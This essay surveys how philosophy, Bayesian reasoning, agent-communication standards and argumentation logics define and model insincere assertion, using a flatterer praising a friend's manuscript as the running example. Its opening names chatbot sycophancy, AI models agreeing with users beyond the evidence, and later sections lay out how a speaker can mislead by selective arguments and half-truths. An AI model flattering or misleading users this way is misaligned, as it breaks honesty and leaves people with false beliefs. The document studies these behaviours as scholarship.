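# Insincere assertion in formal models of dialogue: saying what one does not believe in order to please the listener

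## What is an insincere assertion, and what must a model contain to represent one?

An assertion is an utterance that presents something as true, and it is insincere if the speaker does not believe what she presents. People make insincere assertions to get money, to stay out of trouble, and very often just to be nice. Philosophers have argued about lying since Augustine. Logicians, economists and computer scientists came to the subject much later and wanted a description of the insincere speaker exact enough to work out what her listener will end up believing. Speakers who say nice things to please have lately attracted extra attention because chatbots often agree with their users beyond what the evidence supports, a tendency known as sycophancy.

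For example, Ann has written a manuscript and asks her friend Bea whether it is good. Bea has read it and thinks it is not good, but she says that it is. We will call the proposition that the manuscript is good *p*.

A model of even this exchange needs five separate entries: whether *p* is true, what Bea believes about *p*, what she says, why she says it, and what Ann believes afterwards. Each can change while the others stay the same. Bea may have terrible taste and dislike an excellent manuscript. She may want to cheer Ann up or to get Ann's help with her own book, and Ann may or may not believe her. A model that substitutes one entry for another cannot represent some of these cases. If it infers Bea's belief directly from her words, no speaker can be insincere. It also cannot distinguish a liar from someone who is merely wrong if it treats what she believes as the truth.

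| Case | Is *p* true? | What Bea believes | What Bea says | What a trusting Ann then believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere truth | Yes | *p* | "It's good" | *p*, correctly |
| Honest mistake | No | *p* | "It's good" | *p*, wrongly |
| Lie | No | not *p* | "It's good" | *p*, wrongly |
| Bluff | Either | Neither (she never opened it) | "It's good" | *p*, right or wrong by luck |
| Lie that happens to be true | Yes | not *p* | "It's good" | *p*, correctly |
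| Misleading truth | No | not *p* | "I read it in one sitting" (on a very long train journey) | *p*, wrongly |

The term "bluff" in the fourth row comes from *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (van Ditmarsch, 2011), which sorts announcements by whether the speaker believes *p*, believes its opposite, or is uncertain. An honest mistake counts as a "truthful" announcement in this scheme, because the speaker believes *p* even though *p* is false.

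A lie can happen to be true. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) retells a famous example from Sartre's story *The Wall*, in which a prisoner thinks his comrade is hiding with some cousins but tells his interrogators that the man is in the cemetery. The comrade is in fact there, and the guards arrest him. On the usual definition the prisoner has lied, although he has deceived nobody about where his comrade was.

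The table has no column for motive because almost any motive could go with almost any row, though motive causes most of the difficulty.

### The rule Bea breaks

Speech act theory treats utterances as actions (promising, ordering, asserting) and asks what rules govern each one. *A Formal Account of Dishonesty* (Sakama, Caminada and Herzig, 2014) quotes the philosopher John Searle's version, in which a speaker who asserts something "commits himself to a belief in the truth of the expressed proposition". The sincerity condition requires the speaker to actually have that belief. When Bea says "it's good", she takes on the full commitment without having the belief.

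The sentence "Your manuscript is good, but I don't believe it is" illustrates the commitment. It is not contradictory, and it would be true in the fifth row of the table. But Sakama and colleagues prove that no consistent speaker who is aware of her own beliefs can say it sincerely, since she would have to believe both that the manuscript is good and that she does not believe it is. On their account, sincerity depends only on the speaker, so whether Ann believes the compliment does not affect whether Bea is sincere.

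In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) described conversation as a cooperative effort in which participants normally expect one another to follow certain maxims. Under the maxims of quality, a speaker should try to make her contribution true, and more specifically should not say what she believes to be false or what she lacks adequate evidence for. Bea's lie breaks the first of these specific maxims, and a bluff breaks the second. Grice compared this to baking a cake, where someone who needs sugar does not expect a helper to hand over salt.

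Irony breaks the maxim openly. If Bea had rolled her eyes and said "Oh, a masterpiece", Ann would have seen the breach and looked for another meaning. Grice thought that a quiet violation, by contrast, was liable to mislead.

Grice also listed "Be polite" among the further maxims that people normally observe. He set it apart from his own maxims, which he had framed as if the purpose of talk were the effective exchange of information, though he admitted that this was too narrow. His essay therefore covers both truthfulness and politeness, which conflict in Bea's case, but it doesn't say how much truth she may give up for how much kindness. Answering that requires numbers, which Grice didn't provide.

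### Does a lie need an intention to deceive?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the traditional definition of lying as four conditions: the speaker makes a statement, believes it to be false, makes it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. Bea plainly meets the first three.

Researchers disagree about the fourth condition. The philosopher Thomas Carson imagined a student who has cheated in an exam and tells the dean that he has not. The student knows the dean does not believe him, but he denies cheating because the dean punishes only students who confess. He does not intend anyone to believe him, yet it seems natural to call him a liar. Carson and others therefore drop the fourth condition.

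They cannot just delete it, though, because every actor and ironist would then count as a liar, so they replace it with another condition. Carson requires the speaker to warrant the truth of what she says, that is, to give a kind of guarantee. Andreas Stokke requires her to propose that it become common ground, meaning something that both parties accept for the purposes of the conversation. Roy Sorensen's definition is the shortest, "asserting what one does not believe", and it would count the bluff in the table as a lie as well.

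Some defenders of the fourth condition insist that the student does intend to deceive. Others use Carson's own idea against him, doubting that the student can be guaranteeing anything if he knows that the dean already knows the truth. Jennifer Lackey loosens the link to deception, requiring only an intention to conceal information. She also describes "selfless assertion", in which a speaker says what she believes to be false without intending to deceive, and thinks such a speaker deserves praise. Her best-known example is a creationist teacher. Schäfer (2024), in *It's not a lie if you're not intending to be deceptive*, argues that this example works against her, because the teacher is a liar by Lackey's own test of concealment.

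Bea's case can be compared with two from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In the first, a wife tries on a new dress and asks her husband whether it looks good on her. He thinks it ugly and too tight, but he says yes. This white lie is still a lie under the traditional definition, because he wants her to believe him. In the second, a servant tells an unwelcome visitor that "Madam is not at home". He does not expect to be believed and means only that the visit is inconvenient, which is closer to speaking in code. Bea seems more like the husband, unless she and Ann belong to a writers' group whose members call every manuscript good and both know this, in which case she is closer to the servant.

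But suppose that Bea wants Ann to be happy for the afternoon and has not thought about what Ann will believe. If making Ann believe *p* is the only way to make her happy, one can argue that Bea wants that too, and so is an ordinary liar. But Ann might instead be pleased because she now thinks that Bea admires her work, whatever Ann thinks of it herself. Bernard Williams's version of the definition would cover this case, since it lets the intended deception concern the speaker's belief instead of the fact. Or Ann might just enjoy hearing a kind word. Bea then has no intentions about Ann's beliefs, so she lies by Stokke's definition but not by the traditional one.

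Many of the acts Searle studied, including statements, are not defined by an intended effect on the hearer. So Bea has made a statement even if she doesn't care how it affects Ann's beliefs, and a model that assumes every speaker wants to change the listener's mind would misdescribe her in that case. It seems cleanest to call Bea's words a lie because she believes them false, and to record any intention to deceive separately.

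"Deceive" is a success verb. On the traditional definition, Bea deceives Ann only if she intentionally brings Ann to hold a false belief that Bea knows or believes to be false. If Ann sees through a lie, Bea has still lied but has not deceived her. A model can therefore determine whether Bea lied from facts about Bea alone, but to determine whether she deceived Ann, it also needs Ann's beliefs and the facts about the manuscript.

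### Speakers who do not care

The indifferent Bea resembles the bullshitter in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1986 essay *On Bullshit*. Frankfurt argued that a liar must think he knows the truth in order to avoid saying it, whereas a bullshitter needs no such conviction because he does not care how things are.

Some logicians use "bullshit" for what the table calls a bluff, which can be confusing. A bluffer has no belief about *p*, whereas Frankfurt's bullshitter does not care whether *p* is true and may know that it is false. *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars* (Stokke and Fallis, 2025) recounts how Frankfurt himself came to accept this. His later example was an advertiser who decides what to put in an advertisement without caring what is true, but who sometimes knows that it is false and so is both bullshitting and lying.

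Stokke and Fallis explore a test for telling lying from bullshitting. If a speaker would have said *p* for the same reason whether she believed or disbelieved it, the truth is not guiding her, and she is bullshitting. Their clearest case is a Fourth of July orator who tells the story of George Washington and the cherry tree to look patriotic, though she believes it is false. She would have told it for the same reason had she thought it true, so she is bullshitting as well as lying. Jerry, who invents a dinner with his mother to get out of one at Ben's house, is lying but not bullshitting. If the dinner with his mother had been real, he would have mentioned it because it was true.

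Bea's result on the test depends on why she would have praised a manuscript that she liked. If she would have praised it because she liked it, she is like Jerry, a truthful person who made an exception. If she would have praised it just to please Ann, and her own opinion would have matched only by coincidence, she is like the orator. Two flatterers could say the same words and hold the same beliefs but still differ in this way.

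The test is not clear-cut. Stokke and Fallis concede that people rarely say something only because it is true, and that a critic could resist the distinction in their middle case, a woman who claims that it always rains in Chicago in order to sell an umbrella. The critic could say that perhaps she too would have said it because it was true, and been glad of the sale. Stokke and Fallis offer a reply but no proof. The test is also awkward to model because it depends on what Bea would have said, and why, in a situation that never arose, which no transcript of the conversation contains.

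### What Ann should believe

Ann has only Bea's words to judge by. If she trusts people easily, she can't tell Bea's lie from a sincere compliment. If she already suspected that the manuscript was bad, she has to decide whether Bea is mistaken, bluffing or lying, as van Ditmarsch notes sceptical listeners must in general.

Probability theory gives her a way to do this without settling on one answer. Write Ann's credence in *p*, her degree of belief, as a number between 0 and 1. The odds are that number divided by what is left over, so a credence of 0.5 means odds of 1 to 1, and a credence of 0.75 means odds of 3 to 1. Bayes' rule then takes a very simple form:

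odds on *p* after the message = odds on *p* before the message × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of hearing the message if *p* is true, divided by the probability of hearing it if *p* is false.

Suppose Ann's initial credence that the manuscript is good is 0.5, and Bea misjudges one in ten good manuscripts and one in ten bad ones. If Bea is frank, she calls a good manuscript good with probability 0.9 and a bad one good with probability 0.1. The ratio of these probabilities is 9, so "it's good" raises Ann's odds from 1:1 to 9:1, and her credence to 0.9.

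Now suppose Bea is kind and says "it's good" half of the time when her verdict is unfavourable. She then praises a good manuscript with probability 0.9 + 0.1/2 = 0.95 and a bad one with probability 0.1 + 0.9/2 = 0.55. The ratio of these probabilities drops from 9 to about 1.7. When she praises a manuscript, an informed listener, who allows for her kindness, raises the probability that it is good only to about 0.63. A naive listener, who updates as if Bea had no wish to please, still raises it to 0.9.

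Bea's criticism is as informative as it was when she was frank. She now says "it's not good" with probability 0.05 if the manuscript is good and 0.45 if it is bad. The ratio is still 1 to 9, so Ann's probability that the manuscript is good still falls to 0.1. If Bea praises everything, her praise is equally likely whether the manuscript is good or bad, and Ann learns nothing from it.

That last case bears on the dispute about bullshit. The orator would have told her story whether or not she believed it, so her telling it is no evidence either way. But Jerry would also have given the excuse of dinner with his mother either way, though for different reasons, so his excuse is equally useless to Ben as evidence. The difference between lying and bullshitting may be real, but it does not affect the listener's calculation. Ann needs to know how often Bea says such things when she does not believe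 them.

Giving Bea credences also lets a model represent misreports, which the table cannot show. A misreport is a stated degree of confidence that differs from the speaker's own. Bea makes one if she thinks it 30 per cent likely that the manuscript is good but tells Ann that she is 90 per cent sure it is. On Carson's definition, a speaker who thinks her statement is only *probably* false meets the belief condition for lying. The traditional definition requires her to believe that it is false, and it is not obvious whether a credence of 0.3 in a statement counts as believing it false.

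Formal models differ mainly in which of these quantities they assume and which they derive. Logical models assume what each participant believes and a rule for how announcements change listeners' beliefs, and they derive who believes what afterwards. Van Ditmarsch deliberately leaves out intention and morality. Probabilistic models assume the listener's starting credence and how heavily the speaker weighs being kind against being informative. Game-theoretic models assume what each side wants and derive how often Bea will praise work she dislikes, which the calculation above assumed to be one half.

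## How do the dialogue rules of software agents treat an assertion the speaker does not believe?

A software agent is a program that acts for somebody, for instance by buying goods or negotiating a delivery. Agents from different makers need a shared language to communicate, and the two best-known ones both explain messages in terms of beliefs and intentions. The first is KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, for which Yannis Labrou and Tim Finin described how messages affect what the participants believe and intend. The second comes from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, a non-profit association of companies and universities, and its definitions are precise enough to apply to Bea.

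The foundation's standard, FIPA (2002), contains 22 types of message. The basic one is *inform*, and its definition has two parts. The feasibility precondition is what must hold before an agent can perform the act at all. The rational effect is what the agent wants to bring about. If Bea is to inform Ann that *p*, they are:

- Feasibility precondition: B(Bea, *p*) ∧ ¬B(Bea, V(Ann, *p*))
- Rational effect: B(Ann, *p*)

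B(Bea, *p*) means that Bea believes *p*, and the symbols ∧ and ¬ mean "and" and "not". V(Ann, *p*) means that Ann already has a view on *p*, whether she believes it, believes its opposite, or is unsure but leans one way. So Bea must believe *p* and must not think that Ann already has a view on it. Bea wants Ann to believe *p* as a result, but nothing guarantees that she will.

Bea thinks the manuscript is not good. The logic behind the standard requires an agent's beliefs to be consistent, so she cannot also believe *p*. She therefore fails the first clause of the precondition, and although her message to Ann is labelled "inform", she has not informed Ann of anything, even dishonestly. She would also fail if she were bluffing, because she would have no belief about *p*. If she were honestly mistaken, she would pass, since the precondition does not require *p* to be true.

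The other message types don't let Bea offer insincere praise either. If Ann already leans towards thinking her manuscript good, the right type is *confirm*, which also requires Bea to believe *p*. If Ann thinks it is bad, the right type is *disconfirm*, which requires Bea to believe that Ann's opinion is false. Even *agree* is an inform about the sender's own intentions, so an agent that "agrees" to deliver a parcel without meaning to has not agreed. Bea can either tell Ann that the manuscript is not good or send a *refuse*, which the standard provides for an agent that will not let the other party know what it believes.

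FIPA acknowledges in a footnote that an agent might sometimes not want to be sincere, for example to protect confidential information, but puts such cases outside the scope of its standard.

The rules for the receiver are more awkward. One formal property entitles anyone who observes an act to believe that its lasting preconditions held, so Ann may conclude from the message that Bea believes *p*. But according to the accompanying text, whether Ann herself comes to believe *p* depends on how far she trusts Bea's sincerity and reliability. If the message alone entitles her to conclude that Bea is sincere, it is hard to see why she would also need to trust Bea's sincerity.

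Philosophers of language had a way to avoid this problem. Gaudou, Herzig and Longin (2006), in *Grounding and the expression of belief*, recall that Daniel Vanderveken separated the conditions for an assertion to succeed from the conditions for it to be free of defects. An assertion succeeds only if the speaker expresses a belief in *p*, and it is free of defects only if she also has that belief. On this account Bea's assertion succeeded but was defective, which seems right. The sincerity condition became a problem for the software standard because the standard made it a condition for success instead of a condition for being free of defects.

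### Nobody can check what an agent believes

In *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, Singh raised a more practical objection about open systems, where agents come from many designers and serve different interests. A company whose agent buys from a stranger's agent cannot see the stranger's code, so it cannot tell whether that agent believed what it said, and so cannot tell whether it followed the standard. Singh also argued that even someone who knew every detail of an agent's construction could not determine its beliefs uniquely under the theories then available. He concluded that a semantics made only of beliefs and intentions could not serve as a requirement on agents or their designers.

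He also thought such a semantics misrepresented communication. Raising a hand at an auction counts as a bid whatever the person had in mind, and clicking "submit" on a shopping site authorises the charge.

His repair was to define messages by the commitments they create. Following the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, he held that every communication carries three claims, each open to challenge: that it is true, that the speaker is sincere, and that the speaker is justified in making it. When Bea informs Ann that *p*, she accordingly takes on three commitments:

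1. to Ann, that *p* is true;
2. to Ann, that Bea believes *p*;
3. to the group in which they are dealing, that she has reason to know *p*.

The sincerity condition remains as the second commitment, but violating it no longer makes the act fail. Bea has informed Ann and is committed to what she said. The table applies both definitions to the six cases from the previous section.

| Case | Is it an inform act under the 2002 standard? | Which commitments to Ann does Bea break? |
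|---|---|---|
| Sincere truth | Yes | None |
| Honest mistake | Yes | That *p* is true |
| Lie | No | That *p* is true, and that she believes *p* |
| Bluff | No | That she believes *p*, and if *p* is false, that it is true |
| Lie that happens to be true | No | That she believes *p* |
| Misleading truth | Yes | None |

In the last row, Bea complies fully with both definitions, because she read the manuscript in one sitting, believes that she did, and wants Ann to believe it. Neither definition covers what Ann will infer about the book's quality from the remark.

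The commitments also differ in how easily anyone can check them. Ann can challenge the claim that *p* is true, and someone can then investigate it, though this is hard when the question is whether a novel is good. To check whether Bea believes *p*, Ann has to infer Bea's beliefs from her other statements and actions. Singh conceded that nobody can do this reliably without strong assumptions about how the other agent works, and he ruled out using this part of the meaning in open systems. A lie that happens to be true therefore breaks only the commitment about belief, which nobody can enforce.

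### Opinions on the public record

Gaudou and colleagues stayed closer to the original standard, still describing assertion in terms of belief but making the beliefs public. They call information *grounded* for a group when it has been publicly expressed and no member has objected, whatever the members think in private. Suppose Bea praises the manuscript to Ann in front of their writers' group. It is then grounded for the group that Bea believes *p* and that she intends Ann to believe it. The preconditions also concern only the public record, not her real opinion. For example, Bea must not already have told the group that she does not believe *p*. The other members may privately think that she has lied, but they cannot deny that she has committed herself.

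This gives the group a way to catch her. Grounded information must be consistent, so once the record shows that Bea believes *p*, it also shows that she does not believe the opposite. If she tells the same group next week that the manuscript is not good, she violates the precondition that speakers be publicly consistent.

Each record applies only to a particular group, however, so a flatterer can say different things to different groups. In one of the paper's examples, agent 0 privately believes that agent 2 is smart, tells agent 1 in confidence that agent 2 is not smart, and then, when agent 2 joins the conversation, tells them both that agent 2 is smart. The three positions are consistent in the logic because each belongs to a different group. Agent 1 has heard both statements and can judge agent 0's sincerity for himself, but agent 0 has broken no rule.

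### Arguing for something one does not believe

So far Bea has only made an announcement. Some models of dialogue also require her to give reasons if Ann asks why she likes the manuscript. *An analysis of formal inter-agent dialogues* (Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud, 2002) gives each agent a private belief base and a public commitment store, which contains everything the agent asserts.

A belief base may be inconsistent, and it has layers, with the firmest beliefs in layer 1. Here is a small one for Bea.

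| Layer | Bea's beliefs |
|---|---|
| 1 | The plot falls apart. If the plot falls apart, the manuscript is not good. |
| 2 | The prose is clear. If the prose is clear, the manuscript is good. |

An argument for a claim is a minimal consistent set of beliefs from which the claim follows, and it is as strong as its weakest belief. Bea therefore has an argument for *p* from the prose, at layer 2, and a stronger argument against *p* from the plot, at layer 1.

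Which of these she may voice depends on her assertion attitude. The 2002 paper had two attitudes, and a longer version, Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud (2003), in *Properties and complexity of some formal inter-agent dialogues*, added a third, the careful one:

- A *confident* agent can assert any claim for which it has an argument.
- A *careful* agent can assert a claim for which it has an argument, unless it has a stronger argument for the opposite.
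- A *thoughtful* agent can assert a claim only if it has an acceptable argument for it. An argument is acceptable if no other argument contradicts one of its premises, if it is stronger than every argument that does, or if other acceptable arguments defeat the ones that do.

A confident Bea can tell Ann that the manuscript is good, because she has an argument from the prose. A careful Bea cannot, because the argument from the plot is stronger. A thoughtful Bea cannot either, because there is an objection to a premise of her argument for *p*, that clear prose makes this manuscript good. If the plot makes the manuscript bad even though the prose is clear, that premise is false. The objection relies on a layer 2 belief, so it is as strong as the argument for *p*, which needed to be stronger.

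A careful agent can sometimes assert what a thoughtful agent cannot. Suppose Bea has no opinion on the plot or the prose, but weakly believes that Ann's teacher praised the manuscript, and thinks that if so it must be good. She also firmly believes that the teacher has never seen it, and so cannot have praised it. Bea can say that the manuscript is good if she is careful, since she has no argument that it is *not* good, but not if she is thoughtful, because she has a stronger argument against her own evidence.

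The confident Bea can equally well assert that the manuscript is not good. Parsons and colleagues note in passing that an agent able to assert both a claim and its opposite chooses one, but give no rule for choosing. A flatterer can be a confident agent who always chooses whichever the listener would like to hear.

Suppose she does this, and Ann is sceptical, which in this system means that she accepts only claims for which she has an acceptable argument. The conversation goes as follows:

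1. Ann asks whether the manuscript is good.
2. Bea asserts that it is, and *p* enters Bea's commitment store.
3. Ann has no argument for *p* yet, so she challenges the claim.
4. Bea replies that the prose is clear and that, if the prose is clear, the manuscript is good. Both statements enter her store.
5. Ann considers each statement, finds nothing against either in her own beliefs, and accepts them.
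6. Ann now has an acceptable argument for *p*. She accepts it, and *p* enters her commitment store as well.

On the public record, Ann and Bea now agree that the manuscript is good. Ann did everything a sceptic should, but she could only examine the reasons that Bea gave her, and neither of them mentioned the plot. Bea could also have answered any challenge. Parsons and colleagues prove that an agent with any of the three attitudes can always do so, because it only asserts claims for which it has an argument.

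Agents in the system determine what they know by checking which claims they have acceptable arguments for. By that standard, this Bea knows that the manuscript is not good but has said that it is, so she seems insincere. But Parsons and colleagues offer a more innocent reading of the confident attitude, in which the agent saves effort by saying something that seems reasonable and looking into it only if somebody objects. They also point out that a confident but sceptical agent may put forward an argument that it would not accept from anyone else, and compare this to talking with a child. The model therefore permits insincere assertions but represents them in the same way as hasty ones.

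Bea still needs some argument for *p* to assert it, so she cannot flatter someone by inventing a compliment with no basis. Much real praise works this way, with people looking for the one nice thing they can say about the manuscript and then saying it.

Simon Parsons later allowed for outright lies in a system he and Sklar described in *How agents alter their beliefs after an argumentation-based dialogue*. Each agent also has a model of what the other believes and a separate store of the lies it has told the other, meaning claims whose negation is in its own belief base. It can use these lies when it builds arguments, so it can keep defending them. A bluff would not go into the store, because a bluffer doesn't believe the opposite of what she says. Parsons and Sklar leave the store empty for most of their analysis.

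They are mainly interested in what the participants believe after the conversation. They compare four rules for updating the belief base and favour one under which the listener adds every claim for which she has newly gained an acceptable argument. If Ann follows this rule, she adds *p* to her private belief base. She can then tell other people that her manuscript is good and be sincere even by the strict standard of the thoughtful agent, although the claim came from someone who never believed it.

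### From what Bea said to what she thinks

Taking sincerity out of the rules makes them enforceable, because an observer who keeps a list of commitments can tell whether Bea has contradicted herself without knowing what she believes. But lies and honest mistakes leave the same record. If Bea had sincerely thought the manuscript good and said the same things in the same order, her commitment store would be identical. A consistent flatterer passes every test, and looks better than an honest critic who rereads the book and changes her mind, at least in a system like that of Parsons and colleagues, which has no move for retracting a statement.

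Ann still needs a way to infer Bea's belief from the record. The argumentation theorist Douglas Walton proposed one in *A Dialogue Model of Belief* (2010). Roughly, one may presume that someone believes a claim if she has committed herself to it, does not readily give it up under questioning, and relies on it in her own reasoning and actions. The presumption lapses if contrary evidence turns up. This is better than taking Bea at her word, because acting on a compliment may be harder than standing by it. If Bea defends the manuscript all evening but then finds excuses not to show it to her own publisher, Ann has some reason to doubt that Bea meant her praise. The scheme is weakest where Bea never has to act on what she said, as with most compliments.

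In *FIPA Communicative Acts in Defeasible Logic*, Boella, Governatori and colleagues turned a similar idea into formal rules. They regarded the original sincerity condition as plainly wrong for persuasion and negotiation, and attached public beliefs to the *role* an agent plays in a dialogue, separately from the agent's private beliefs. When Bea informs Ann that *p*, it follows strictly that Bea's role believes *p*, but only by default that Bea herself does. A second, higher-priority rule blocks the default conclusion if Ann's role believes that Bea is insincere, but does not establish the opposite. If Ann suspects flattery, she concludes only that she can't tell from the compliment what Bea thinks of the manuscript, not that Bea dislikes it.

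Similar rules cover Ann. In a cooperative exchange, her role adopts *p* if it regards Bea as reliable, and by default Ann then believes *p* herself, unless she is known not to be trusting. In a persuasion dialogue, Boella and colleagues suggest treating silence as consent, so her role adopts *p* unless she challenges it. Since people rarely challenge compliments, her role would usually adopt a compliment even when she doubts it.

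These defaults also require Ann either to take Bea's word as a guide to Bea's opinion or to disregard it. She cannot discount a compliment according to how often Bea is kind, as she could with Bayes' rule.

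## How does logic separate a lie told to please from other dishonesty?

Rules that an outsider can enforce have to leave out what Bea thinks and what she is after, and these are what distinguish one kind of dishonesty from another. Sakama and colleagues put both back. Their logic takes Bea's beliefs and intentions as given, without asking how anyone would find them out. It has three operators:

- B(Bea, *p*) means that Bea believes *p*.
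- I(Bea, *p*) means that Bea intends *p* to be the case.
- C(*p*) means that Bea communicates *p* to Ann. (The full version names both of them, but here Bea does all the talking.)

The operators can nest, so I(Bea, B(Ann, *p*)) means that Bea intends Ann to believe *p*. Nobody in this logic believes, intends or communicates a contradiction. Everyone is aware of her own mind, so if Bea believes *p*, she believes that she believes it, and if she does not, she believes that she does not. She also believes everything that follows logically from her beliefs, and the same holds for what she intends and communicates. The paper admits that this is far too much for a real person.

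| Act | In symbols | What Bea does |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere communication | C(*p*) ∧ B(Bea, *p*) | Says the manuscript is good and thinks so |
| Lie about truth | C(*p*) ∧ B(Bea, ¬*p*) ∧ I(Bea, B(Ann, *p*)) | Says it is good, thinks it is not, and wants Ann to think it is |
| Lie about truthfulness | C(*p*) ∧ B(Bea, ¬*p*) ∧ I(Bea, B(Ann, B(Bea, *p*))) | Says it is good, thinks it is not, and wants Ann to think that Bea likes it |
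| Bluff (the paper's "bullshit") | C(*p*) ∧ ¬B(Bea, *p*) ∧ ¬B(Bea, ¬*p*) | Says it is good without having opened it |
| Withholding information | ¬C(¬*p*) ∧ B(Bea, ¬*p*) ∧ I(Bea, ¬B(Ann, ¬*p*)) | Thinks it is not good, does not say so, and wants Ann not to find out |

Sincere communication and bluffing each have an "intentional" version, which adds that Bea wants Ann to believe *p*.

The philosopher James Mahon distinguished the two kinds of lie and illustrated the second with a crime boss. The boss has discovered that one of his men is an undercover FBI agent, and tells him there are no informants in the organisation. He can't expect the agent to believe this, since the agent is an informant himself, but he wants the agent to think that the boss believes it. Flattery can work the same way, if Bea's admiration is what pleases Ann.

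Speech act theorists often assume that saying *p* also expresses a belief in *p*. Given this assumption, Sakama and colleagues prove that a lie about truthfulness is an ordinary lie about a different sentence, "I believe that the manuscript is good".

The assumption also has a consequence for bluffs, which they don't draw. If Bea never opened the manuscript, she has no belief about *p* and is aware that she has none. So when she says "it's good", she also expresses a belief she knows she doesn't have. If she wants Ann to think she has that belief, she is bluffing about the manuscript but lying about her own opinion.

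### "It's good, but I don't believe it is"

The proof that nobody can say this sincerely takes three steps. Suppose that Bea does.

1. Sincerity requires her to believe the whole sentence, B(Bea, *p* ∧ ¬B(Bea, *p*)). So she believes *p*, and she also believes that she does not believe *p*.
2. Because she believes *p*, she believes that she believes it: B(Bea, B(Bea, *p*)).
3. She now believes both that she believes *p* and that she does not. The logic forbids contradictory beliefs, so she cannot have been sincere.

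If Bea dislikes the manuscript and says the same words, the contradiction disappears. She believes that the first half is false and the second half is true, which is why Sakama and colleagues can also prove that the two halves are never both lies. They further prove that joining a lie to an intentional sincere statement makes the whole statement a lie. Bea can therefore lie with this sentence, which might even sound natural as "It's good, I just can't see it myself."

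However, Bea cannot use it to lie about truthfulness, because she would have to intend Ann to believe that Bea believes the whole sentence. Ann follows the same logic and can work out that nobody believes such a sentence. Since Bea cannot intend something impossible, she cannot intend Ann to believe this.

### Misleading Ann without asserting anything false

Bea can also avoid saying *p*. If she thanks Ann for the manuscript and quickly asks about Ann's mother, she withholds information. Every lie about truth also involves withholding, because someone who says that the manuscript is good does not say that it is not.

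A half-truth is more elaborate. Recall that Bea read the manuscript in one sitting because she was stuck on a long train journey, and call "I read it in one sitting" *r*. Telling Ann *r* is a half-truth if all of the following hold:

- C(*r*) ∧ B(Bea, *r*) ∧ I(Bea, B(Ann, *r*)): she says it, believes it and wants Ann to believe it.
- ¬B(Bea, B(Ann, *p*)): she doesn't think that Ann already believes the manuscript is good.
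- B(Bea, B(Ann, *r* → *p*)): she thinks Ann believes that if Bea read it in one sitting, it is good.
- B(Bea, ¬*p*) ∧ ¬C(¬*p*): she thinks it is not good, and does not say so.
- I(Bea, B(Ann, *p*)): she wants Ann to conclude that it is good.

The FIPA standard and Singh's commitments both let this remark pass, but here what Ann will infer is part of the definition.

In an earlier classification, *Truth, Lies and Bullshit*, Caminada called this manoeuvre deception and pointed out that it relies on listeners who jump to conclusions. If you tell someone that Tweety is a bird but not that Tweety is a penguin, she will probably conclude that Tweety can fly. A listener who drew only conclusions that were certain would know less but would believe nothing false. The later logic does not allow such jumps, so Ann needs a bad rule of thumb (*r* → *p*) for the half-truth to work.

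Caminada's *Truth, Lies and BS* also restates his three classes in terms of arguments. This helps with the "confident" Bea of the previous section, who praised the prose and kept quiet about the plot, because the rules there could not distinguish an insincere speaker from a hasty one. In brief, a lie goes against the arguments the speaker has, while bullshit is based on very few of the arguments she could have had. The Bea who knew about the plot was lying. A Bea who had read only the first page and liked the prose would have been bullshitting. The first Bea was also deceiving Ann, because she gave her a selection of arguments that led her to the wrong verdict.

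### Where the wish to please goes

None of these definitions mentions a reason for being dishonest. Let *h* mean that Ann is pleased, so that Bea's aim is I(Bea, *h*).

Suppose Bea intends to please Ann, written I(Bea, *h*), and is sure that Ann will be pleased only if Ann believes the manuscript is good, written B(Bea, *h* → B(Ann, *p*)). In the logic, it does not follow that Bea intends Ann to believe the manuscript is good, an intention that would make Bea an ordinary liar. An agent intends whatever follows *logically* from what she intends, but no axiom turns her beliefs about cause and effect into intentions. Whoever builds the model has to add Bea's intention about Ann's belief as a separate assumption.

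Sakama and colleagues have another category, lying with an objective, for speakers who lie in order to achieve something. Bea lies about *p* with the objective *q* if:

1. I(Bea, B(Ann, *q*)): she wants Ann to believe *q*.
2. ¬B(Bea, B(Ann, *q*)): she doesn't think that Ann believes it yet.
3. B(Bea, B(Ann, *p* → *q*)): she thinks Ann believes that if *p* is true, so is *q*.
4. B(Bea, ¬*p*) ∧ C(*p*): she believes that *p* is false, and says it.

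The speaker doesn't have to want Ann to believe *p* itself. Their example is a woman who tells a telephone salesperson that she has something on the stove. She doesn't necessarily want him to believe that she is cooking, only that she can't talk now.

Substituting *h* for *q* causes two problems. The first clause concerns a belief, so Bea's aim would have to be that Ann *believe* she is pleased. This is odd but fairly harmless, since pleased people usually know they are pleased. The third clause is a more serious problem, because Ann would have to reason that if her manuscript is good then she is pleased, and so deduce that she is pleased. But her manuscript could be good and she could still be unhappy. Bea actually expects that *believing* the manuscript good will please Ann, or B(Bea, B(Ann, *p*) → *h*). The first problem also appears in one of the paper's own examples, in which a salesperson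 lies about a product's quality so that a customer will buy it. In the formula, the objective is that the customer *believe* the proposition "buy".

The definition works better if Bea aims at a belief that would please Ann, such as that she has talent. Bea wants Ann to believe this, doesn't think she already does, and expects her to infer it from the manuscript being good. All four clauses then hold, but Ann's pleasure no longer appears in the formula. A vanity publisher who praises the manuscript so that Ann will believe in her talent and pay him to print it satisfies the same clauses, so the logic can't distinguish Bea's lie from a swindle, though it can distinguish it from a bluff or a half-truth.

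Caminada discussed motives, but in prose rather than symbols. A financial adviser on commission wants his clients to believe something in particular, which gives him a reason to lie or mislead. An adviser paid by the hour doesn't mind which product they buy as long as he seems knowledgeable, which gives him a reason to bullshit. A flatterer who praises a manuscript resembles the adviser on commission, because saying "it's bad" would not serve her purpose. If she never opened it, she also resembles the hourly adviser, which makes her an intentional bluffer.

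But suppose Bea knows the manuscript is bad, wants Ann to be happy for the afternoon, and does not care whether Ann believes her. She is not sincere, and she is not bluffing, because she has a definite opinion. She doesn't intend Ann to believe anything about the manuscript or about Bea's opinion of it, so neither definition of lying applies, nor does lying with an objective, which also requires her to want Ann to believe something. If she would like Ann not to conclude that the manuscript is bad, she is withholding information. If she doesn't mind about that either, she falls into none of the categories, although she has told Ann something she believes to be false. Sakama and colleagues prove that sincere communication, lying and bluffing cover all the possibilities, but only for speakers who intend to be believed.

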